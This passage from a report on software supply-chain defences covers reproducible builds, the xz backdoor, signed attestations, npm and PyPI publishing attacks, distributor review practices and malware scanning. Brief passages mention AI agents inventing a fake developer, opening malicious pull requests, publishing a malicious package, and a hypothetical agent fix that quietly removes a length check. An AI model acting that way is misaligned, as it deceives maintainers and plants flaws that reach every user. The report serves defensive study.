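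The match rate falls much further if every byte has to agree. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tested two rebuilding tools on 10,449 popular PyPI releases that contained only Python code. Oracle's macaron rebuilt 68.0 per cent of the releases, and 15.4 per cent of those rebuilds were identical to the published file. Google's OSS Rebuild rebuilt 56.5 per cent, and 19.1 per cent of those were identical. With each tool, about one in ten of all the releases matched exactly, whereas nearly all of Debian's packages pass this kind of test.

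That difference affects how much attention a mismatch deserves. In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated build of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and the project's own release process published a hidden cryptocurrency miner on PyPI. An independent rebuild from the public source would have produced a different file, but most rebuilt PyPI packages differ from the published ones anyway, so the mismatch would not have stood out. In Debian, where mismatches are unusual, it would have been a good reason to investigate.

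Dietrich and White use a program that ignores differences they consider harmless, such as comments, line endings and the version of a well-known build tool. By this measure, 60.2 per cent of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9 per cent of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published package, counting only those where the source also matched. Ignoring these differences makes the remaining mismatches more informative, but it also gives an attacker a reason to study what the program ignores. Solarin and colleagues do not claim that a package is proven safe when it has only the differences they ignored.

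Both approaches depend on finding the right source. For freezegun 1.5.2, a Python testing tool, macaron picked the commit that started the release process. That process updated the version number in a later commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead, without any error. The two tools disagreed about the repository or commit for 186 of the 5,066 releases that both could rebuild. Some of those projects had just moved, but an attacker who can change which commit a tag points to after publication could also mislead a rebuilder.

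### Google's rebuilding service

OSS Rebuild, which Google launched for PyPI, npm and crates.io in July 2025, is the closest thing to a reproduce.debian.net for registries. It works out how to build a package, compares its own version with the published one after removing known harmless differences, and publishes a signed statement if they match (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). It won't publish one if the package contains code that is missing from the public repository. Pleat's maintainer could keep publishing from her laptop without changing anything.

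This suits an arrangement that gives the work to distributors, but coverage is still limited. Google's *OSS Rebuild* states that the service handles only the most popular packages in each registry. Solarin and colleagues compared it with their own program on 600 widely used packages. OSS Rebuild verified 158 and their program verified 331. On crates.io packages that OSS Rebuild didn't usually cover, it verified none and their program verified 74 per cent. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it already supported, verifying 46 per cent while their program verified 39 per cent, because people had written build instructions for packages with unusual requirements. Solarin and colleagues ran only one version of OSS Rebuild, and Google's engineers might have got better results with it.

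Rebuilding also gets harder with time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 83.7 per cent of 18,904 once-reproducible app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, would still build at all. A distributor would do best to rebuild a release when it arrives, while the necessary tools and downloads are still available.

Some people reject reproducible builds altogether because of the effort they take. The blog post *Reproducible Builds* (2024) asserts that they do nothing for supply-chain security and consume a great deal of time and energy. They do take effort, but the computing can be modest. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on a single Apple computer, or under two minutes per attempt. The claim about security is too strong, because Ultralytics suffered the kind of attack that a rebuild can expose. The claim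 is much easier to defend for the best-known recent attack.

### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor of 2024 targeted ssh, the program administrators use to log in to servers. On Debian and Fedora, ssh loaded a system library that loaded xz's compression library, so xz was a transitive dependency of ssh. Anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on an affected machine. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor only because he was investigating why ssh had become half a second slower.

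The attacker, by then an xz maintainer, had split the malicious material between two places. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how the harmful program was in the public Git repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions that unpacked it were only in the release archive, in an altered build script. As a result, the library could contain the backdoor if it was built from the archive, but not if it was built from the repository.

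Debian built xz from the archive, which already contained the backdoor. A rebuilder would have started from the same archive, unpacked the same hidden program and obtained the same hash. Suozzo confirms that the compromised package was fully reproducible. The rebuild would have correctly shown that Debian's build machine had added nothing.

Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the altered script. But archives often contain extra generated files, as Pleat's does, and curl's Daniel Stenberg defends including them. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) points out that checking these files is tedious and that the time would be better spent auditing the source code. A reviewer facing hundreds of harmless differences might easily have passed over xz's script, which looked like ordinary configuration code.

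Malka's alternative is to build the software from both the archive and the repository and compare the results, so that harmless extras in the archive don't show up as differences. When he tried this on the malicious release, his first comparison found two identical libraries, because the attacker had programmed the backdoor to install itself only under certain conditions, which NixOS didn't meet. After he changed a setting, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210, and the larger one contained a function from the backdoor. Debian would have had to run the comparison in its own build environment.

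PostgreSQL, a database project, has instead made the archive itself reproducible. Anyone can generate it from the repository and check that it matches the published one. This lets the maintainers keep their ready-made files, but each upstream project has to make its own archive reproducible.

All three checks would have missed the test files, which were the same in the repository and the archive. They would also have missed the whole attack if the attacker had put the altered script in the repository. That would have been riskier, since more people read the repository than the archive, but a maintainer had the access to do it.

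Suozzo's team responded to the xz backdoor by recording what happens during a build. In *Trust Nothing, Trace Everything*, Suozzo argues that without these records, a reproducible build shows only whether the outputs match. The records show which programs ran, which files they opened and what they downloaded. The build of the malicious xz version read three test files even though the tests were switched off, while builds of earlier versions had read none. A program that normally prints the first lines of a file also wrote compiled code, which only a compiler should do. Suozzo concedes that these signs are obvious partly because of hindsight. Still, the check could have worked even if the altered script had been in the repository, because it looks for changes in behaviour between versions.

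### When the compiler is compromised

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to certain programs and copies its malicious code into each new version of itself that it compiles. The compiler's source can then be clean. If every rebuilder uses that compiler, their builds will match, and all of them will contain the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler's method of *diverse double-compiling* can expose this. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The tester also compiles that source with the suspect compiler. If the builds are reproducible, the last two results should be identical, and a difference may reveal hidden code. A match is reassuring unless both original compilers contain the same backdoor. Another defence is to build all the tools up from a program small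 enough to inspect by hand. Malka mentions that developers of Guix, a relative of NixOS, have reduced their starting program to 357 bytes.

### A harmful change that reproduces perfectly

None of these comparisons would catch a harmful change that an AI agent submitted openly. Suppose the agent's four-line fix for Pleat stops the crash but also removes a check on the length of incoming data, and the maintainer merges it. The archive still matches the repository, Debian's package still matches the archive, and all three rebuilders still get 9f3c. These results are all correct, but the flaw reaches every user. If myNetwork's creator had accepted the malicious pull request from the AISI test, his next release could have passed the same comparisons.

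If the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI had no public repository, a registry that required a successful rebuild would have refused it. But an agent that can write a malicious package can also put its source in a new repository a few minutes earlier. The package would then match its source, and a stranger would have had no particular reason to read either.

A rebuild becomes valuable once somebody reads the source. If an expert spends two days on Pleat 2.4.1 and finds nothing wrong, matching hashes show that her conclusion also applies to the file Debian's users install. She might still overlook the missing length check, and further rebuilds would not reveal it.

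## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Signed records take less work than rebuilds. The publisher signs a statement about the file at release, and anyone can later check who signed it and whether the file has changed.

### Signatures, trusted publishing and attestations

To sign a release file, Pleat's maintainer runs a program that combines the file's hash with her secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key approved exactly those bytes. The signature does not show whether she built the file from the public source, or whether the person holding the key is honest. For example, Jia Tan signed the backdoored releases of xz with a valid key.

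Users also need to know which public key belongs to the maintainer. For years PyPI accepted PGP signatures, an older kind that requires maintainers to manage their own keys. According to PyPI (2024), a review found many that neither PyPI nor its users could verify. PyPI no longer supports PGP signatures. npm signs every release with its own key, which shows that the file came through npm but not who wrote or built it.

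*Trusted publishing* lets a maintainer publish a package without a stored password or token. She registers a workflow, a script that an automation service runs to build and publish the package, and the registry gives that workflow short-lived permission to upload. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), PyPI introduced the system in April 2023, and crates.io and npm followed in July 2025. Trusted publishing shows that the registered workflow uploaded the file, but not what went into it.

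An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. The most common kind records the artifact's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and how it was built. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists the contents: the repository and commit, details of the workflow, and the date the attestation entered a public log.

### One release, step by step

Suppose Pleat's maintainer stops publishing from her laptop and registers a GitHub workflow with npm. Version 2.4.1 then goes out as follows:

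1. She tags the release, and GitHub starts the workflow on a fresh machine.
2. GitHub issues the workflow an *identity token*, a signed note that names the repository, the workflow file and the tag. It expires within minutes.
3. The workflow builds the package and creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a free signing service, which returns a short-lived certificate linking the key to the workflow.
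4. The workflow signs a statement that contains the artifact's hash, the commit and the build details. It enters the signature in Sigstore's public log, where nobody can quietly alter it, and throws the secret key away.
5. The workflow presents another identity token to npm. If the details match the maintainer's registration, npm accepts the upload.
6. A user's installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the statement. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, which shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired.

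The maintainer has no long-lived key to lose. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool get attestations by default.

The installer still has to compare the repository in the certificate with the one it expects for Pleat. Anybody can create a repository, put malicious code in it and obtain a genuine attestation for the result. If the installer checks only that some valid attestation exists, the malicious code will pass.

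### What a build record has to guarantee

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, grades build systems by how hard it is to falsify their records. The table lists the levels in SLSA's *Build* and what each would mean for Pleat.

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses | Pleat's release |
|---|---|---|---|
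| 0 | None | None | The maintainer uploads a file from her laptop |
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation | Her laptop also writes a record, which she or an intruder could edit |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build | If somebody swaps the file later, it no longer matches the record |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build | Other jobs on the service cannot interfere with the build |

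Even a Level 3 record can name the wrong commit. Solarin and colleagues found packages where this had happened innocently, because the release workflow saved a later commit before publishing. A reviewer who read the named commit would have read slightly different source from what was published. The same kind of workflow misled a rebuilder about freezegun.

None of the build levels requires anyone to read the source, so a flawed fix from an AI agent can have an accurate Level 3 record.

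### Genuine records for malicious releases

The Ultralytics attack of December 2024 came in two waves. In the first, the attacker tampered with the build cache, which holds files that GitHub keeps from earlier runs to save time. The project's real workflow picked up the altered files, built two malicious versions and published them with valid attestations. In the second, the attacker published two more versions using an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. These later versions had no attestations, as PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains.

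Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. According to the security company Socket, William Woodruff, who had helped build the attestation system, corrected him, saying that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. The attestations also gave investigators a signed time and an exact source reference. Once PyPI's staff knew that the first versions had come through the workflow, they could rule out a stolen token and look for malicious code in the repository or the build. This made the investigation much quicker, but it did not help people who had already installed the package.

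In May 2026 an attacker did the same thing on a larger scale to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker got in through a pull request, because a misconfigured workflow ran code from outside contributors before anyone had approved it. That code could write to a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, the attacker's code searched the machine's memory for the identity token and published directly to npm.

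SLSA (2026) reports that the attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, but concedes that they did not protect users. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the workflow file itself had not changed, so reviewing it again would not have helped. A build that outsiders can interfere with also fails to meet the purpose of SLSA Level 3, even though its provenance record has a valid signature. When GitHub launched trusted publishing for npm, it said the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Ten months later, the attacker extracted one from memory. The credential was due to expire soon afterwards, but this did not prevent the attack because the attacker needed only six minutes.

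Refusing the pull request protected myNetwork, but the attack on TanStack worked without anyone merging anything. An agent that can open hundreds of pull requests can also look for projects that it can compromise just by opening one.

A third case is less well documented. getcommit.dev, a security vendor's blog, reports that on 1 June 2026 an attacker took over a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's code and added commits unconnected to the project's normal history. Red Hat's own pipeline then built and published 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. If this account is right, checking that the commit named in the attestation belonged to the reviewed main branch might have caught the attack.

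Attacks through a project's own trusted publisher are so far a small part of the total. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 4,229 malicious versions of established packages. Attackers had published 119 of these, about 3 per cent, through the trusted publisher. The 119 versions belonged to only 46 packages, fewer than the 74 in the TanStack and Red Hat reports combined, so the census probably missed some. Most attackers still have easier routes, and checking for missing attestations could expose those attacks.

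### Maintainers' complaints about npm

npm moved its users towards trusted publishing rather abruptly. On 9 December 2025 it revoked the last of its "classic" tokens, which attackers had often stolen. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, collected the complaints that followed. The developer Adam Jones pointed out that trusted publishing could not handle a package's first release, and that maintainers had to set it up by hand on npm's website for each package. Someone with a hundred packages would have to do this a hundred times. The alternative was a short-lived token, which a maintainer might have to replace separately in each repository.

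Others objected on security grounds that trusted publishing worked with only a few automation services and did not require a second login factor at release. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, declined to recommend it for critical projects. That caution looks sensible after the TanStack attack, in which a hijacked workflow could publish without any human action. Nicholas Zakas, who created the code checker ESLint, thought npm focused too much on credentials and wanted it to look for unusual releases instead, as credit card companies look for unusual purchases.

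npm has since fixed some of this. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, a package can now have several registered workflows. With only one allowed, some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for their other releases, and a leftover token of that kind was what the Ultralytics attacker used in the second wave. Every registered workflow can now send a release to npm's holding area, but can publish directly only if the maintainer opts in. She cannot approve the release until npm has scanned it for malware.

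The approval step addresses the OpenJS Foundation's main concern, provided that maintainers leave direct publishing off. When a package allows several workflows, npm accepts an upload that matches any one of them, so each added workflow gives an attacker another possible way in. None of these changes makes a package's first release easier.

### How many packages have records?

The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on what one counts.

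| What was counted | Share with an attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, by latest release (2026) | 2.0 to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |

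Most packages on a registry rarely change, and many have had no release since attestations became available. This probably explains most of the gap between the first row and the others. The figure for popular npm packages is the most relevant to a distributor interested in new releases of critical packages. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 of its projects use trusted publishing.

Projects that publish attestations sometimes omit them from later releases. Santos-Grueiro followed 188 packages that had published a stable release with an attestation, and 19 of them later published one without. An installer therefore can't treat every missing attestation as a sign of theft.

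### Does anyone check?

PyPI verifies attestations when it receives them and rejects any that fail. This leaves open what happens when a package has no attestation, or has one from an unexpected repository. *PEP 740*, the Python standard behind PyPI's system, makes no recommendation on whether installers such as pip should verify attestations.

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional check since November 2025. It ranks trusted publishing above provenance and provenance above nothing, and refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned it on, and tested how well it works.

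To estimate the benefit, he reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen account or token to publish malicious releases, 41 in all. The check would have flagged 17 of these, all in the five attacks on packages with earlier evidence. He also estimated that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the check by adding their own evidence. For 13 of those 15, an attestation from any repository would have been enough, because pnpm does not compare repositories.

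The check also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, along with 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Of the 16 failures among popular packages, 14 were caused by a single release, version 6.3.1 of semver, a package for comparing version numbers. In 2023 a maintainer copied a security fix to an older series of versions and published the release by hand, which pnpm treats as a possible takeover.

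A hurried fix and an attack can look identical in public records. In March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package for sending web requests, and published a malicious version 0.30.4. Neither that version nor the genuine 0.30.3 had provenance, and both came from the same account. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found in the public records was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have left alone.

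He suggests letting each project declare which workflows may publish it and having the registry refuse all other releases. In the same cases, this rule would have stopped the same 17 malicious releases. It would also have refused 31 of the 34 releases responsible for pnpm's failed installations, so maintainers would have to send urgent fixes through the workflow too. This seems manageable, because when pnpm blocked a security fix that the uuid project had published by hand, the project released it again through its workflow five days after the first attempt.

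npm and crates.io already let a package refuse uploads made with tokens. In the reconstructed attacks, that setting would have stopped all 20 releases published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 from a stolen account, whose holder could simply change the setting. A registry could delay such changes and announce them publicly.

### AI assistants that install software

AI coding assistants increasingly install packages in place of human users. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether assistants look at signed records first. Shan published a fingerprinted, time-stamped protocol in a restricted archive on 22 August 2026, eight days before the first trial, so the results could not influence what counted as a check.

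The study used six research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each:

- one without any added record;
- four with one valid record each: a list of components, a signed release, a build attestation or a statement of the project's official channels;
- two with a signature or an attestation from the wrong identity;
- one with all four valid records;
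- one with contradictions in the project's own descriptive files.

Three models (Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5) each had to install the copies, in some trials with a step that asked for approval before every command. Shan scored the 1,920 trials from the computers' logs rather than the models' own reports.

In nine trials (0.5 per cent), the assistant opened a record before deciding whether to install. The assistant was Sonnet 5 in all nine. It opened attestations most often, in 4 of 192 trials. The trials do not show whether the assistants would have noticed a wrong signature, because none of them ran a command to verify anything.

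Stronger models did no better in a smaller set of trials. Claude Fable 5 opened no records in 50 attempts and GPT-5.6 none in 72, while Kimi K2.6 opened one in 72. Fable cost about a dollar per trial, roughly ten times as much as Sonnet.

Shan's formal test found no detectable difference between copies with records and copies without (p = 0.50). That comparison means little, since an assistant could not open a record that wasn't there. The very low rate at which assistants opened records that did exist is much better evidence. It is still limited, because the assistants installed local copies without internet access and so could not have consulted Sigstore's log, and each setup used one fixed prompt. The study also had no human comparison group, and many developers would probably have typed the install command just as quickly.

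Assistants may have had few chances to learn to verify signatures and attestations. In an earlier sample of 30 such projects, Shan found two with signed releases and one with an attestation. Shan recommends building verification into the program that runs the assistant, so that every installation is checked whether or not the model initiates the check. A package manager or registry could do the same for people.

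### Could a signed record show who wrote the code?

A signed record might work better than the Linux kernel's disclosure tag, which nobody could verify. Suppose an agent writes Pleat's four-line fix. The company that runs the agent signs a statement that model X produced a change with a certain hash, the maintainer signs a second statement that she reviewed it, and both are published with the release.

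A packager would then know which model wrote the code, information that is currently lost when a project merges an agent's work under a person's name. If researchers later found that model X tended to mishandle length checks, or that someone had tampered with the model, distributors could search for every release containing code it wrote. The maintainer might also read the code more carefully before putting her name to a review.

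Some of the tools for checking code's provenance already exist. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, covering a project's history and the continuous enforcement of its rules. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes collections of human-certified components that would use SLSA and Sigstore to show that a certified module is authentic.

Records signed by an AI company could be good evidence that a particular model wrote a piece of code, because only the company holds its signing key. They could never show that no model was involved, because a contributor who wants to hide an agent's work can paste it into an editor and commit it as his own. Changing one space gives the code a new hash, so it no longer matches the signed record. The contributor can also run an openly available model that signs nothing. Extra scrutiny of declared AI code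 would tempt honest contributors, as well as attackers, to omit the declaration.

The reviewer's half is easier to fake. In the AISI test, the agent invented a developer, and a signature from that developer would have been valid because Sigstore's certificate shows that the signer controls an account, not that the signer is a real person. A distributor could stop invented reviewers by accepting reviews only from people it already knows, but that would not stop someone using a stolen account or a patient attacker like Jia Tan.

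Even if the reviewer is real and honest, her signature shows only that she approved a certain hash at a certain time. She may have read every line or just glanced at the description. Requiring her to touch a security key would show that somebody was at the computer. Measuring the time between opening a change and approving it could expose a 2,000-line review that took six seconds, but anyone who knew about the check could wait before approving.

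Shan's study contains an extreme example. In the trials with an approval step, the logs record that all 4,498 requests were granted, but a script granted them.

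## What do distributors review before they accept a package?

Distributions had people approving packages long before anyone signed attestations, and many publish their reviewers' instructions. These mainly cover licences, names and packaging. They rarely include reading the upstream code for security problems, and they require much less review once a package is in the collection.

### New packages

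Someone who wants to add Pleat to Debian but isn't allowed to upload packages needs a *sponsor*, a Debian developer who checks the work and uploads it under her own signature. According to Debian's instructions for sponsors, she should never upload a new package without reviewing it. She compares the source archive with the one the upstream project published, looks for licence problems, runs a program that finds common packaging mistakes, and asks why each file is there. Then she builds, installs and tries the software. She should also consider whether the upstream code is mature or full of security holes, but the checklist has no step for auditing that code.

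Debian's new-packages team then checks the package for licensing and packaging policy but leaves serious bugs to the packager, according to Debian's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team*. These checks can still involve a lot of reading, and Debian's *ftpmaster handout* (2025) lists "manual review of every file" among the causes of delay. The team's public dashboard now shows the reviewer's name, the version and the verdict for packages the team has reviewed.

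In Fedora, another packager reviews each new package in a public bug report. Fedora's *Package Review Guidelines* require the reviewer to run an automatic checker and confirm that the name, licence and packaging follow the rules. In a completed *Package review* of a Rust library, the reviewer ticked boxes to confirm that the licence was right, the build used the proper compiler settings and the package contained no unauthorised copies of other libraries. A package with a well-hidden backdoor could pass all these checks.

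Even this much review depends on reviewers having time. In *Debian package sponsoring guidelines*, Bernat warns packagers that he is picky and may spend a long time on their work. In May 2026 he added that he no longer sponsors new packages because he is too busy.

### Updates

A sponsor who handles an update usually assumes that somebody has already reviewed the whole package. She compares the old and new versions and has to understand every difference she sees. But for a new upstream release, Debian's instructions suggest filtering the comparison to show only the `debian` folder, which holds the packaging files. Pleat's four changed lines are outside that folder, so the sponsor of version 2.4.1 might see only a new changelog entry. A packager with her own upload rights doesn't need a sponsor.

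As far back as 2007, in a Debian mailing list exchange titled *Updated Debian Maintainers Keyring*, a developer admitted that sponsors check a person's work less thoroughly as they come to trust that person. He added that few developers review every line of upstream changes either.

In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, Kekäläinen (2025) still describes Debian packaging as mainly solo work. He knows of no system in Debian that checks whether an "upstream" archive came from the upstream project, and he has come across packagers who made the archive by hand because that was easier than fixing their configuration. He also concluded that a diligent packager with good tools could not reasonably have spotted the xz backdoor while importing the release. This is one expert's judgement about an exceptionally careful attack, but it suggests that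 reading the diff would not catch every backdoor.

Fedora's draft procedure, *Package Review Process with Containers*, does not require another review for later changes. Fedora's packagers may not have time for one. *Bug-monitoring expectations and Fedora GNOME packages* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a 2020 discussion in which the developer Michael Catanzaro said that most of Fedora's GNOME packagers looked after dozens of packages each and were only "passingly familiar" with them. Five of his colleagues each had between 182 and 511 open bug reports. People with that backlog are unlikely to read the full diff of every new release.

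*The FOSS repository system is broken*, a post by a volunteer nixpkgs packager, explains that nixpkgs automatically runs most packages' own tests and that packagers use the release notes to decide what else to try. If an upstream project replaces a release it has already published, the hash no longer matches and the packagers have to find out whether something malicious has happened, but an ordinary new release doesn't prompt this investigation.

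The table compares these collections with General, the default registry for Julia, a programming language popular in science.

| Collection | Before a new package enters | Before an update enters |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | A sponsor, if the packager needs one, and the new-packages team | A sponsor reads the packaging changes, if the packager needs one |
| Fedora | Another packager works through a checklist | No second review |
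| CRAN | A volunteer inspects it by hand | Mostly automatic checks |
| nixpkgs | A committer reads the recipe | A committer reads the changed recipe, or a bot merges it |
| conda-forge | A reviewer reads the recipe | The packager can merge it herself |
| Julia's General | Automatic checks, and three days in which anyone can object | Automatic checks and a 15-minute wait |

The volume of new versions explains much of this pattern. In *Policies around registering AI-created packages in General?*, an early 2026 discussion among Julia developers, one participant estimated from a quick look at the records that new versions outnumber new packages by at least 100 to 1. He concluded that the first registration was the registry's only real quality check.

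Distributors have little reason to assume that upstream projects have reviewed all the code in their updates. In 2022 Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams measured how much of the changed code had a recorded review in recent updates of the most downloaded packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems. In about half of the updates, only part of the changed code did. Fewer than one package in ten had a full review for every update in the sample. The study predates the recent growth in agent-written code, and a recorded review may have been only a quick glance.

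### openSUSE and the Deepin desktop

openSUSE, a Linux distribution sponsored by the company SUSE, has a stricter rule for the parts of a package that could do the most damage. Under openSUSE's *Package security guidelines*, SUSE's security team must approve certain features before a package can enter the distribution. One of these is a new *D-Bus service*. D-Bus lets programs on the same computer ask each other to do things, and its services often run as *root*, the account that can change anything. A flaw in such a service can therefore give an ordinary user control of the whole machine.

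An automatic check enforces the rule. *Audit dnf5daemon D-Bus files for whitelist* records a case where the check rejected a package because the hash of a D-Bus file was not on the approved list, with an instruction to the packager to request a review. The hash covers the file that announces the service, so a later change to the service's program may not trigger another review.

The Deepin desktop, from the Linux distribution of the same name, went through this review process for more than seven years. *Removal of Deepin Desktop from openSUSE due to Packaging Policy Violation* (SUSE Security Team, 2025) recounts that a volunteer packager requested the first review of a Deepin component in December 2017. The security team was reorganising and took about six months to start. It found that any user could run certain commands as root, and it did not approve the component until August 2021.

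In 2019 the reviewers found that the service behind the desktop's file manager let any user add anyone to any group and overwrite almost any file on the system. Later releases fixed some of these problems but introduced new ones, so the reviewers never approved the file manager.

In April 2021 the packager bypassed the reviews by adding a package called deepin-feature-enable without telling the security team. During installation, it displayed a "license agreement" saying that the security team had doubts about Deepin's security but that the desktop needed some extra components to work properly. If the user typed "y", the package extracted the unapproved files from archives in two other packages and copied them into the system's folders. The automatic check did not flag the files because no package installed them in the normal way.

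The team noticed in January 2025, almost four years later, when a reviewer examining another Deepin component installed the whole desktop for the first time in a long while and saw the dialogue. The team had assumed that most of Deepin's services had already been reviewed, but the packager had never submitted some of the core ones.

In May 2025 openSUSE announced that it would remove Deepin from Tumbleweed, its continuously updated edition, and from the coming Leap 16.0. From the older Leap 15.6 it would remove only the package with the dialogue. Users could still install Deepin from a separate repository that the security team does not check. The team didn't think the packager had meant any harm, since the dialogue was open about the security concerns. Deepin's developers promised to fix the remaining problems by the end of that month. The following winter, SUSE Security Team (2026) examined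 Deepin's services again after an attempt to bring some of them back.

Arch Linux also packages Deepin. In the Arch mailing list thread *openSUSE removes Deepin from official distro on security grounds*, an Arch packager replied that the distribution had no policy violation to deal with, but that the same security concerns applied to Arch.

SUSE's reviewers found security problems nearly every time they looked at a Deepin component, although they looked at only a small fraction of its code. But nobody compared what they had approved with what users ended up running. Doing a test installation, accepting every dialogue and listing the resulting files could have exposed the bypass in 2021. Slow reviews also gave an apparently well-meaning packager a reason to look for a way around them. Any distributor that makes agent-written changes wait for a reviewer should expect some packagers to do the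 same.

### Malware scanners

Registries receive too many releases to review them as SUSE reviewed Deepin, so they rely on programs that look for malware. In July 2026 npm began scanning every new release before anyone could install it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan usually takes about five minutes but sometimes takes 15 or more. npm then publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Publishers may be able to appeal a block. Releases in npm's holding area go through the same scan.

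The scanner may not be new. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes a GitHub engineer who wrote in April that npm already scanned every version. The engineer said that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code. The engineer added that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted, because wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of releases would disrupt hundreds of legitimate ones daily.

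An invented example shows why it is difficult to screen releases automatically. Suppose npm receives 30,000 releases a day, 300 of them malicious. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would raise 270 correct alarms and 297 false ones. If npm automatically blocked every flagged release, more than half of the blocked releases would be harmless.

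npm's scanner could clear most releases in five minutes and hold the doubtful ones for a person to review, which is one of the outcomes GitHub describes. So npm hasn't necessarily automated the decision to block, though OpenSourceMalware argues that it must have, because people couldn't confirm hundreds of detections a day and still give an answer in five minutes. GitHub has not published how many attacks the scanner catches or how many harmless releases it stops, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

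Legitimate security tools are especially likely to set off false alarms. npm now asks their publishers to declare content that might trigger them and explain its purpose in a separate file, and later versions must keep the declaration. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will fill one in. That is probably true, but the declaration can still help npm's staff recognise legitimate tools if they don't treat it as proof.

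The author of the OpenSourceMalware post, who studies malicious npm packages, expects the scanner to catch:

- code that contacts internet addresses known from earlier attacks;
- code that openly sends passwords, access tokens or cryptocurrency wallets to a stranger;
- installation scripts that download and run another program without disguising it;
- crude imitations of popular package names.

These are predictions, not test results, but such attacks are common, and blocking them before installation would prevent harm. The same author expects the scanner to miss code that activates only on a certain date or in a certain place, and attacks that keep the harmful code in the source repository instead of the package. He also mentions packages that start out clean and turn malicious in a later release. npm would scan that release too, so the attacker would still have to disguise the harmful code.

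A flaw in otherwise normal code is even harder to spot. The Pleat fix that drops a length check doesn't steal data or make network connections. It looks like a slightly shorter decompression routine, but an attacker can exploit it later by sending someone a specially made archive. A reviewer has to know what the missing line was for to recognise the problem.

### Sharing the results of a review

Few users could read all their dependencies this carefully on their own, but they could share the work. With cargo-vet, which Ronacher recommended, each organisation chooses whose review records to accept. The tool then compares those records with a project's dependencies and reports an error for any version that no trusted reviewer has read.

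Suppose that Pleat also exists as a Rust package of 6,000 lines. An engineer at a browser company spends two days reading version 2.4.0 and records that it is safe to use in a product. When 2.4.1 comes out, she reads only the four changed lines and records that the change from 2.4.0 to 2.4.1 is safe too. The backup company accepts the browser company's records. cargo-vet combines the two records, which together cover all of 2.4.1, and lets the backup company's build continue.

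Version 2.5.0 then changes 900 lines while the engineer is on holiday, so the backup company's check fails because nobody has reviewed the new version. Its developers can stay on 2.4.1, or they can read the 900 lines themselves and publish their own record. They can also add an exemption, which lets the build continue without a review. The exemption stays in the project's files, where a colleague can see that nobody has read this version.

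The engineer reads the files that the registry distributes, so her record applies to what users will install. This works well for Rust's source packages, but a reviewer of an npm package might find only minified code. The engineer is also more likely to notice a missing length check than a Debian sponsor who filters out the upstream changes.

The reviewer can still miss a flaw. Under cargo-vet's usual standard for production software, she must study the riskiest operations closely but need not check all of the package's logic. One acceptable record is enough by default, so if she misses a flaw, every company that relies on her record misses it too. An organisation can reduce this risk by accepting records from fewer people, but it then has to review more code itself.

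### Julia's rules for AI-written packages

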